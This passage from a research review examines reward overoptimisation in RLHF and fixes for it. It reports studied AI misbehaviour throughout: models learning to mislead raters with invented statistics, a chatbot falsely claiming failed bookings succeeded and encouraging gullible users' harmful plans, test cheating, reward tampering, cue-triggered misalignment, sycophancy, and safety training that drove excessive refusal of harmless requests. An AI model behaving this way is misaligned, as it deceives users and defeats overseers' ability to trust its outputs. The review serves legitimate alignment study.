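| Bad, but one model overrates it | 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Bad, but all five overrate it | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The mean puts the second answer above the sound one, and the two cautious rules don't. No rule helps with the third answer.

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five proxies, most with 44 million parameters each. In some experiments they flipped 25 percent of the gold model's labels at random, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. Using the mean of the proxies' scores led to overoptimisation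 when the labels were noisy, but neither cautious rule led to any with clean or noisy labels.

The ensembles worked less well under PPO. After 3,000 training steps, the cautious rules had reduced overoptimisation but not eliminated it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest with no noticeable loss in performance. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, and the final gold score was clearly lower. This is a success for added terms, because combining an ensemble with a small penalty prevented overoptimisation without the loss in performance that came with using a large penalty alone.

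With noisy labels, disagreement among the five models, measured by the variance between their scores, grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean score, but only by about 20 percent when the reward included the variance penalty. The penalty evidently worked as intended, keeping the system away from answers that only some of the models overrated.

However, all five models had started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, suspected such models were too alike. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and trained five reward models from each network. On ordinary test comparisons, all 25 models of a given size were about equally accurate. But when two models from different networks each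 had to pick the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons and used a larger reward model to score the results. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original system's 85.3 percent of the time. An ensemble built from one pretrained network raised this to 87.3 percent, and an ensemble built from five raised it to 90 percent. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score often fell while the score being optimised rose. This happened most with single models and least with the ensembles from five networks, where it occurred only with the smallest models.

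The remaining failures were like the third answer in the table:

- Systems trained to be helpful put about half their answers in the form of lists. In the human comparisons, only about 8 percent of answers had that form, and raters had preferred and rejected such answers equally often.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original text.
- Systems trained to write summaries consistent with a news article wrote shorter ones and left out numbers. (A summary without figures can't get a figure wrong.)

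Every member of each ensemble rewarded the change, so designers couldn't have detected the problem from the models' scores. The lists are an especially difficult case because the raters hadn't favoured them, so designers auditing the data would have found nothing to correct. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, so their errors are correlated and averaging can't remove the shared part.

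Much of the later work has reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces separate reward models with one network that has three final layers, or *heads*, each producing its own score. In a test with 15 passes of PPO, its gold score was similar to that of three full models, and neither score fell as it did with a single model. The literature review in *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other ways to do this, such as training small add-on modules instead of whole networks or averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. These methods make ensembles practical for large models, but they don't address errors that the reward models share, and heads on the same network might well share more of them. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends combining reward models as a practical approach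 but states that overoptimisation has no fully satisfactory solution.

### Corrections for length

Longer answers tend to score higher with reward models and often with people too. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised systems write very long answers where a short one would have been better, and *A Long Way to Go* (2023) is a study of length in RLHF. Designers can subtract a fixed amount per word, but the reward model's bias may not grow at a constant rate. Suppose it adds 1 point for the first 100 words and 0.2 for each further 100. A penalty of 0.5 per 100 words leaves a 100-word answer with a bonus of 0.5 and turns a 500-word answer's bonus of 1.8 into a net penalty of 0.7. The penalty would then push the system to write answers that are too short.

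*ODIN* (2024) removes length from the reward without assuming how big the length bias is. Its reward model has two heads that share the rest of the network. Training pushes the first head's score to correlate with length and the second's to be uncorrelated with it, so the second has to rely on content. *ODIN* then discards the first head and trains the language model on the second alone. It reports that this almost eliminates the correlation between reward and length and produces significantly better language models.

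*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which examines how correcting one bias can redirect optimisation pressure, re-examines that evidence. After reinforcement learning, ODIN's systems scored higher than systems trained on an ordinary reward model when their answers were equally long. But the judge had compared each system with the original language model, rather than comparing the systems with each other. The only direct comparison was with a system trained on a length penalty, not with an uncorrected one.

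A later team got poor results with ODIN. Its model had a length-adjusted win rate of 12.19 percent on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers, compared with 18.97 percent for a model trained without any correction. The original model scored 16.97 percent, so training with ODIN had made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* therefore allows that the team may have failed to reproduce the method. The only other result for ODIN so far is favourable but relies on an indirect comparison.

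*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small extra model to learn the curve that relates length to reward, instead of assuming a straight line, and bases the correction on that curve. This improved results on several benchmarks, both with best-of-n sampling and when the language model was trained on pairs of answers labeled by the corrected reward model. Neither test was a long run of reinforcement learning against the corrected reward, where a remaining error would have the most time to grow.

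A correction can also remove too much of the influence of length, because some questions need a long answer. A newer variant of the two-headed design keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. This reduces the influence of length on average but preserves it when the prompt calls for detail.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that lists and copying grew as well as length, so a reward model that ignores length may still overrate both. To find out whether they grow *more* once length no longer raises the reward, researchers have to train systems on the corrected reward, and some tests stop before that step. For example, *Reward Bias Substitution* mentions a test of a formatting correction that measured only the reward model. A correction called CRM, meant to stop irrelevant concepts from affecting the reward, had more encouraging results. On restaurant and film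 reviews, systems trained on the corrected reward relied less on such concepts and judged sentiment more accurately, although the results came without error bars.

### Stopping each reward at its useful limit

Designers often add together several rewards, each for a different quality. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studied a small case in which GPT-2, an early language model, wrote the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched a real reply, and another whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The average of several other automatic measures of quality and variety served as the true score.

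When either of the two rewards was optimised alone, the true score rose and then fell. The reward level at which the true score starts to fall is called the *proxy point*. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best levels were different when both were considered together, so designers can't find each limit separately and combine the results.

The solution was to give each reward a target instead of maximising it. In the version that did best, the system stays as close as possible to the original model while bringing each reward to its proxy point, the score beyond which further increases no longer reflect better output. Training adjusts the weight on each reward to reach these targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target for intent is 0.48. If the system scores 0.40, the weight on intent rises. If it scores 0.52, the weight can become negative, and training pushes the score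 back down. An ordinary weighted sum would keep rewarding higher intent scores past the target.

This method and a close variant beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues had used ten runs to choose those weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points. They had tuned both methods for 128,000 training steps, and then trained for three times as long. The constrained system remained more stable. Few of these experiments test a patch well beyond the optimization pressure its designers planned for. This patch held up because further training doesn't reward a higher proxy score once a system has reached its targets.

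The targets have to be right, though. Setting them 10 percent lower or higher gave worse final results, and with the higher targets the system went past the point where the rewards were useful. One form of the method, which capped the rewards but otherwise maximised them, also did less well, apparently because training became unstable. Moskovitz and colleagues could save time by searching for the targets during a single run, but they still had to check the true score repeatedly, which they acknowledge is a weakness of every approach they tried. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model and finds the target in the same way, by optimising without a KL penalty and watching a gold model's score.

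### Retraining the reward model

None of these corrections changes the human comparisons. Designers can also collect new comparisons on the optimised system's answers and train a new reward model, much as PBRR did in simulators. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting a run of length d into k equal parts, and retraining the reward model before each part, would raise the final gold score by βd log k if α and β stay the same and the distances add up.

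In the earlier invented example, one run to the peak gives 0.90. Splitting the same distance into two rounds, with retraining between them, gives 1.52, and four rounds give 2.14. Retraining helps because the proxy is most reliable near the answers it learned from, and each new round starts there. Retraining doesn't help with ordinary noise, which the α term reflects. The formula also implies unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds, but Gao and colleagues expect it to break down well before that.

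This was a calculation, and they listed the experiment as future work. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) has since taken up the subject. Retraining might also go wrong. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe how the system and its evaluator adapt to each other and often settle on shared blind spots. That is plausible if the raters providing new labels can't see the fault. If they can, new labels are the most direct way to correct it, and the simulator results show that a few rounds can be enough.

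### Written rubrics

Some developers now replace or supplement the learned score with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. For a question about a medicine, the rubric might give 3 points for the correct dose, 2 for naming the main side effects and 2 for saying when to see a doctor. A language model checks the answer against each item, and the reward is the total number of points the answer earns.

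People can read a rubric, which gives it a practical advantage over a reward model. If a system starts to add a warning to every answer, its designers can find the item that rewards warnings and rewrite it. But a rubric is still a sum of separate rewards, so the theorems about omitted attributes and wrong weights apply to it. In the example, no item rewards an answer for being clear or for avoiding false statements about other drugs. The system may also learn to get high scores from the judge with wrong answers, such as a confident sentence that names the wrong side effects.

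Wang and colleagues list rubric grading, learned reward models and language-model judges as typical settings for what they call *evaluator-level exploitation*, in which a system takes advantage of the evaluator's weaknesses, for example by complying selectively or concealing errors. They add that a system can also exploit an objective test, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct, by guessing the answer and inventing the reasoning. Their classification doesn't show whether rubrics fail sooner or later than reward models under the same pressure, which would take an experiment that optimises against both.

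The survey explains all these failures with a *proxy compression hypothesis*. People care about many features of an answer, and any reward compresses them into a few numbers. Very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can then receive the same score, and a system under optimization pressure tends towards whichever is easier to produce. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of this compression and consider ad hoc patches insufficient.

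The hypothesis describes the lists and the missing numbers well. It is less useful as a prediction, because every reward compresses something and it gives no threshold for how much compression is too much. Adding a criterion to a rubric also reduces compression, and the survey includes that among its remedies. "Inevitable" is also too strong for the results above, because the ensemble with a small KL penalty and the constrained rewards both avoided the fall as far as anyone tested them.

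### The gold model is also a proxy

In most of these experiments, the "true" score comes from another automatic scorer. The question about the thing that holds water shows why this matters. When Gao and colleagues increased the number of answers to 30,000, the winning answer described a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given "A sponge". Anyone who judged the experiment by this question alone would conclude that 30,000 samples had worked better than ten.

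The gold model and the proxies are also both language models with an added score, so they can share errors, and optimising a shared error raises both scores. The published conference version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* adds that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Measured peaks may therefore come later than the real ones, and a patch may seem to have eliminated a fall that the gold score just no longer shows.

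Eisenstein and colleagues mainly judged their systems with a large reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies. They found more reward hacking when they used a separate language model that hadn't seen those comparisons, with win rates falling as the systems moved further from the original. The separate judge still rated the ensembles above the single models, so the results support the ranking of the patches more than the claim that reward hacking was nearly gone.

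Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, but this doesn't make the experiments much more realistic either, because a rater who likes to be agreed with makes the same mistake repeatedly. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their design leaves out is the gap between what raters choose and what people want. Studying that gap requires experiments with human raters, whom a trained system may learn to mislead.

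## Experiments that train language models on approval and then add a fix

People approve of answers that look right, and some of those answers are wrong. To measure the gap between approval and correctness, researchers need tasks with known answers and raters who don't know them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, an average of 34 tests.

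They then trained the models with ordinary RLHF. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on human verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and another on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people check code. People mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness.

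Finally, 35 people hired online had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters didn't know which model had produced each output, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' errors, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
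|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. In the first row, the raters chose between two answers and ended up doing worse than chance.

RLHF made the models' errors harder to detect. Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and used invented statistics or selective quotations. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors they missed.

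When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the reward and not in the training method. For a program, rewarding correctness means adding the remaining tests to the two-test reward. Designers can make this fix if someone has already written those tests, but nobody has a similar set of tests for most questions that people ask a chatbot.

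These results also limit what designers can expect from retraining a reward model on new human comparisons, which looked like the most direct repair when raters could see the fault. If raters accept 65 percent of the wrong answers, the next reward model will learn to accept them too. Giving raters more time would probably help, since hardly anyone can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, but commercial raters are often rushed too.

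### Why agreement grows during training

Raters like agreement, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the effect of this preference through two stages. Biased comparisons first produce a learned reward that favours agreement, and optimising against that reward then makes the model agree more often. In tests on several models and datasets, the bias in the reward predicted the direction in which the model's behaviour changed.

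A slight bias can grow during training, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 1.5 points for agreeing with the user. When the user is wrong, an answer that agrees scores 1.5 and a correction scores 1, a gap that means raters would prefer the agreeing answer only 62 percent of the time. Before training, the language model agrees with a mistaken user 20 percent of the time. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

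| Weight of the KL penalty | How often the model agrees with a mistaken user |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

A penalty for agreeing can fix this if it is between 0.5 and 2.5. With a smaller penalty, the model will still agree with a mistaken user, and with a larger one, it will contradict a user who is right. But if agreement earns 4 points on political questions, the penalty there has to exceed 3, so no single penalty works for both kinds of question. Designers would need to know how the bias varies, as they do when they correct a reward model for length.

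*One Bias After Another* (2026) describes an attempt to remove the bias from inside the reward model. The method finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates agreeing with a user's suggestion from disagreeing, and then deletes it. The test measured how often a user's wrong suggestion overturned a choice the reward model would otherwise have got right. Across five reward models and four sets of questions, the correction significantly lowered this rate in 12 of 20 cases, made no significant difference in seven, and raised it from 75.6 to 88.7 percent in one. The correction helps on balance, but a language model trained on the corrected reward can still exploit whatever bias remains.

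### Users' ratings, safety data and a judge

Companies can also train on ratings from ordinary users, which cost them nothing. OpenAI added such ratings to the reward for a GPT-4o update in 2025, and Hibbard's 2004 design relied on a similar signal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this kind of training. One language model chatted with other language models that played users and gave ratings. The chatbot then trained on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and the updated chatbot went through another round.

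The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well at the start in nearly every case. Within a few rounds it learned a different kind of misconduct in each of four settings:

- People who wanted to use drugs, steal or act violently liked encouragement, so the chatbot encouraged them.
- People who asked political questions liked agreement, and the chatbot came to agree with even extreme views.
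- People who were unsure whether to try something harmful gave better ratings later if they had tried it, so the chatbot left out the drawbacks.
- People who wanted to book a ticket disliked hearing that the booking tool had failed. They couldn't see the error, so the chatbot told them that the booking had succeeded.

Most real users wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues changed the first setting to make only some users gullible and dependent on the chatbot. The rest were independent and rated it sensibly. Even with only 2 percent of users in the gullible group, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else proper advice. This increases the total reward because the chatbot gains good ratings from gullible users without losing any from the others.

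Such behaviour is hard to find. Someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 percent chance of seeing none with a gullible user. This chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The tests often failed to detect a change even in chatbots trained only on users who rewarded bad behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of fix, both of which mostly changed the training data rather than the ratings. They first mixed examples from public safety datasets into every round. Even when these examples made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

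The other fix used a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge. Before each round of training, it removed conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but no version of the judge did best in every setting. One version was close to a penalty, because it moved the harmful conversations to the badly rated examples instead of discarding them. Another removed conversations that scored above a low threshold on a five-point scale of harm. Each had some advantage, but the advantages didn't add up when the two were combined.

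In the booking setting, the judge stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is one of the clearest examples of a nearest unblocked strategy in a language model. Like lying, discouraging the trip avoids the bad rating for admitting the error, and the judge mostly didn't flag it as harmful. It's also harder for users to discover than the lie, because someone who decides to stay home won't need the ticket and may never learn that the tool failed.

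The judge failed differently with the users who wanted encouragement or political agreement. It removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. The judge missed replies that were only slightly encouraging, and these earned good ratings. Training on many of them produced a chatbot that encouraged people openly.

No real people took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues admit that the users who enjoyed their bad decisions were unrealistic. A stronger judge might also have detected the nudging. But the harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model. The filter's effect also follows from the set-up, because the users' ratings kept favouring any way of hiding the error that the judge would let through.

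### Cheating on tests

Flattery doesn't work on an automatic test, but a model can write a program that passes the test without solving the problem. Some researchers fear that a model will learn one such trick and go on to others. Wang and colleagues describe a progression from a shortcut on one task to a general strategy of pursuing whatever the evaluator can be made to reward. The user-feedback experiments offer some support for this concern, because harmful behaviour the chatbot learned in one situation consistently carried over to similar situations and often to quite different ones.

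Denison and colleagues (2024) looked for the extreme form, *reward tampering*, in which a model interferes with the process that computes its reward. They trained models on a series of tasks that led from sycophancy to more serious forms of gaming. According to Williams and colleagues, Denison's team found tampering only very rarely. Wen and colleagues object that the rewards were brittle and designed for models to hack, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary training.

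OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that the obvious fix, penalising a model whenever it is seen to cheat, can hide the signs of cheating without stopping it.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to hack rewards in the company's production training environments. Ordinary RLHF afterwards fixed the models' behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks, in which a model acts on its own through tools. A likely reason is that the added training consisted of chats. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) treats the result as an example of misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic has also used a remedy that changes the model's instructions and leaves the reward unchanged.

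### Asking for the bad behaviour

When a reward doesn't match the task, designers usually try to fix the reward, but *inoculation prompting* changes the task to match the reward. If the training data or the reward encourages cheating, developers add an instruction during training that asks for cheating or permits it, and they remove the instruction when people use the model. The idea is that the instruction already accounts for the cheating, so training does less to change how the model behaves without the instruction.

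Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that all cheated by returning the answer to the visible test. Some versions of the training data included an instruction to write code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. Models trained with such an instruction cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than a model trained on the same examples without one. With two of the four instructions, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, probably because the cheating examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid Python.

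They also recreated a way a developer might teach sycophancy by accident. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on arithmetic problems in which the user suggested a solution that was always right. The model learned to praise the user and confirm the solution, and it then did the same for users who were wrong. Adding an instruction during training to treat the user as correct reduced this sycophancy on the same kind of problem and on others. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but the instruction was much less effective when it began with "Respond" instead of "Behave".

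Developers can partly predict which wording will work, because instructions that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training tend to protect against it better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. In the fifth, none of the instructions brought out any cheating, perhaps because the model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its inoculation prompts often failed to bring out harmful behaviour in models that refuse harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play a villainous adviser.

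Inoculation seems to do little harm when the data turn out to be clean. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss in the skills they were training, although one model got worse at following instructions.

Inoculation differs greatly from a patch such as a penalty. A penalty lowers the score for cheating, and the search then finds the next best option. Inoculation is meant to limit how far the habit of cheating spreads, but it leaves cheating as rewarding as before, so there is no blocked strategy to work around. It therefore can't help if the cheating during training is the problem, for example because the developers need a model that solves the task. It also gives no protection if they continue to train the model on the same reward without the instruction.

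### Misbehaviour that depends on a cue

A second paper with the same title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan and colleagues, shows that a model still learns the behaviour it seems to have avoided. They trained a model to write insecure code under an instruction describing it as a malicious, evil assistant. It behaved well without that instruction, but badly when they told it "You are evil". It also showed some bad behaviour under instructions that only mentioned writing code, including one that described it as writing *secure* code.

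Dubiński and colleagues investigated this more systematically by studying *emergent misalignment*, where a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour then misbehaves much more widely. For example, models that learn to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Developers can try to prevent this by mixing good examples into the training data, by training on good examples afterwards, or by inoculation. With each method, the models looked safe in the usual tests but could still misbehave when given a suitable cue.

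In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of recipes, 20 percent for poisonous fish dishes and the rest ordinary recipes for other food. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip," 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4 percent, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the data. When they asked for the answers as a Python string, the rate was 22.3 percent with 20 percent insecure code in the data and 25.0 percent with 90 percent. The good examples therefore almost eliminated the misbehaviour that a standard test would find, but removed much less of the misbehaviour that appeared when the model was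 asked for a Python string. In a further experiment, even training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code didn't remove all the misbehaviour.

With inoculation, the added instruction itself became a cue, as did harmless instructions of a similar form and even some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the model trained on examples it had written itself, or on examples that included reasoning. This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, where models usually learn from their own attempts, but neither condition eliminated the problem.

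All these experiments used supervised training on artificial data, so they don't show how often a commercial model would misbehave in this way. Dubiński and colleagues think the fixes may still be worth using, since they often removed the misbehaviour that needs no cue and made the rest less frequent. But anyone checking whether a fix has worked should test the model in situations that resemble the bad training data, because a fix that changes behaviour only in chat will pass any test that consists of chats.

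### Automated researchers and ten known failures

More recent work has had broader success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour: sycophancy, deception, reward hacking, power seeking, compliance with jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests), obedience to instructions hidden in data, unsupported claims, social bias, privacy violations and concealed uncertainty. For each behaviour, they chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that already showed it.

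The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Five of them worked on each failure for up to two days, proposing training methods, trying them for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and using the scores to decide what to try next. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved behaviour on a separate benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tried the most promising methods on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, and the gains held up. In tests with Petri, a tool in which one language model generates situations to draw bad behaviour out of another, the repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length.

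This is strong evidence that known faults in a model can sometimes be repaired. It is less relevant to repairing a flawed reward, because the agents rarely used one. About 56 percent of their 1,601 methods relied on supervised fine-tuning and 28 percent on preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning was rare because it didn't fit into half an hour. So in most cases the agents taught the model the right behaviour by example, and nothing in the training still rewarded the wrong behaviour.

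In 63 percent of the methods, the agents did add something to keep the model near its original behaviour, either a KL penalty or a share of ordinary training data. Chen and colleagues also repeated the sycophancy work with restrictions on the methods. They measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each run closed.

| Methods that the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
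|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term that refers to a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

Adding one term quadrupled the improvement, although each row comes from a single run. Unlike a penalty on sycophancy, which discourages one bad option, this term specified how the model should answer or which behaviour it should keep.

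*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had reported a similar success a few months earlier with an automated agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak. Both projects came from the same fellowship programme at Anthropic, so neither independently confirms the other.

### Adding tests to the agents' own score

The agents were themselves optimising a proxy, a set of benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues had to keep them from exploiting it. Their experiments on this problem are as relevant to patching as the repairs are.

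When the agents were scored on only one benchmark, they found methods that worked on few others. On obedience to hidden instructions, the best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on the benchmark that supplied the score. It closed only 2.0 percent on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third, at −11.9 percent. Three teams worked on jailbreaks with one benchmark each, and their winning methods also made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks they hadn't seen.

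In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks and combined the scores by the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. This prevents a large gain on one benchmark from offsetting failure on another. Suppose one method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, while a second method closes 40 percent on all three. An ordinary average ranks the first method higher, at 53 percent to 40 percent. The geometric mean gives the first method zero and the second 40 percent. Designers who add terms to a reward usually sum them, and many of the failures described earlier depend on this summing.

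Excessive refusal was harder to prevent. A model that refuses everything will never help with anything harmful, so it can score well on safety while being useless. Chen and colleagues expected this and, in several experiments, rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. In one of these experiments, twelve agents spent a week trying to improve ten aspects of safety at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best method that passed all the checks scored 21.61, and it only just passed. Every method that scored higher, up to 48.02, made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

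This patch worked because the designers had guessed what the search would exploit and could measure it. Without the check, they would have chosen a model that appeared more than twice as safe. The winner ended up right at the limit, which also shows that the agents kept pushing in that direction as far as the check allowed.

The checks on general ability were looser. Across the ten main experiments, every winning method made the model worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. Each drop passed because the tests were too short to rule out a real loss of up to about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues claim only that the methods largely preserved general ability.

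Past some point, higher benchmark scores also brought little further benefit. For deception, Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by benchmark score and used Petri to examine four of them. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the original model scored 7.5. A method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method scored 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. For hidden instructions, the middle method scored 2.5 and the top-ranked method 2.1. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to establish a pattern, but the results suggest that designers could stop early and lose little.

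Someone already knew how to measure all ten failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research is riskier on tasks that are hard to judge, because its results could look compelling and contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Wen and colleagues' raters had the same difficulty with a short reading task. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and say their own problem was comparatively safe to automate because it had benchmarks.

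They also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early model had a combined Petri score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. This makes it harder to argue that such repairs work only on small models.

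But Chen and colleagues tested the repaired model only before any further training, so they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If a developer repaired a sycophantic model this way and then trained it on ratings from people who like agreement, the reward would favour sycophancy again, and training would move the model away from its repaired state.

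## Deployed systems whose reward signals were adjusted

In April 2025 OpenAI added user ratings to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was so sycophantic that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after finishing the rollout. The company explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April, and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

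### The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. These reflect such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and their relative weights determine how the trained model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

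The update also included fresher data and changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

Changes to a reward signal that look harmless one at a time can do harm together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal puts a frank answer 4 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 1.5 points towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 2.5 points after one change and by 1 point after two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.5 points, and training will favour it. Designers who tested each change separately would have missed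 the problem, because the frank answer would have won every test.

OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It relied partly on the same ratings as the new reward, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by flattery would have done well in it. The trial could not expose this fault, just as a group of reward models cannot expose an error they all share.

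Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

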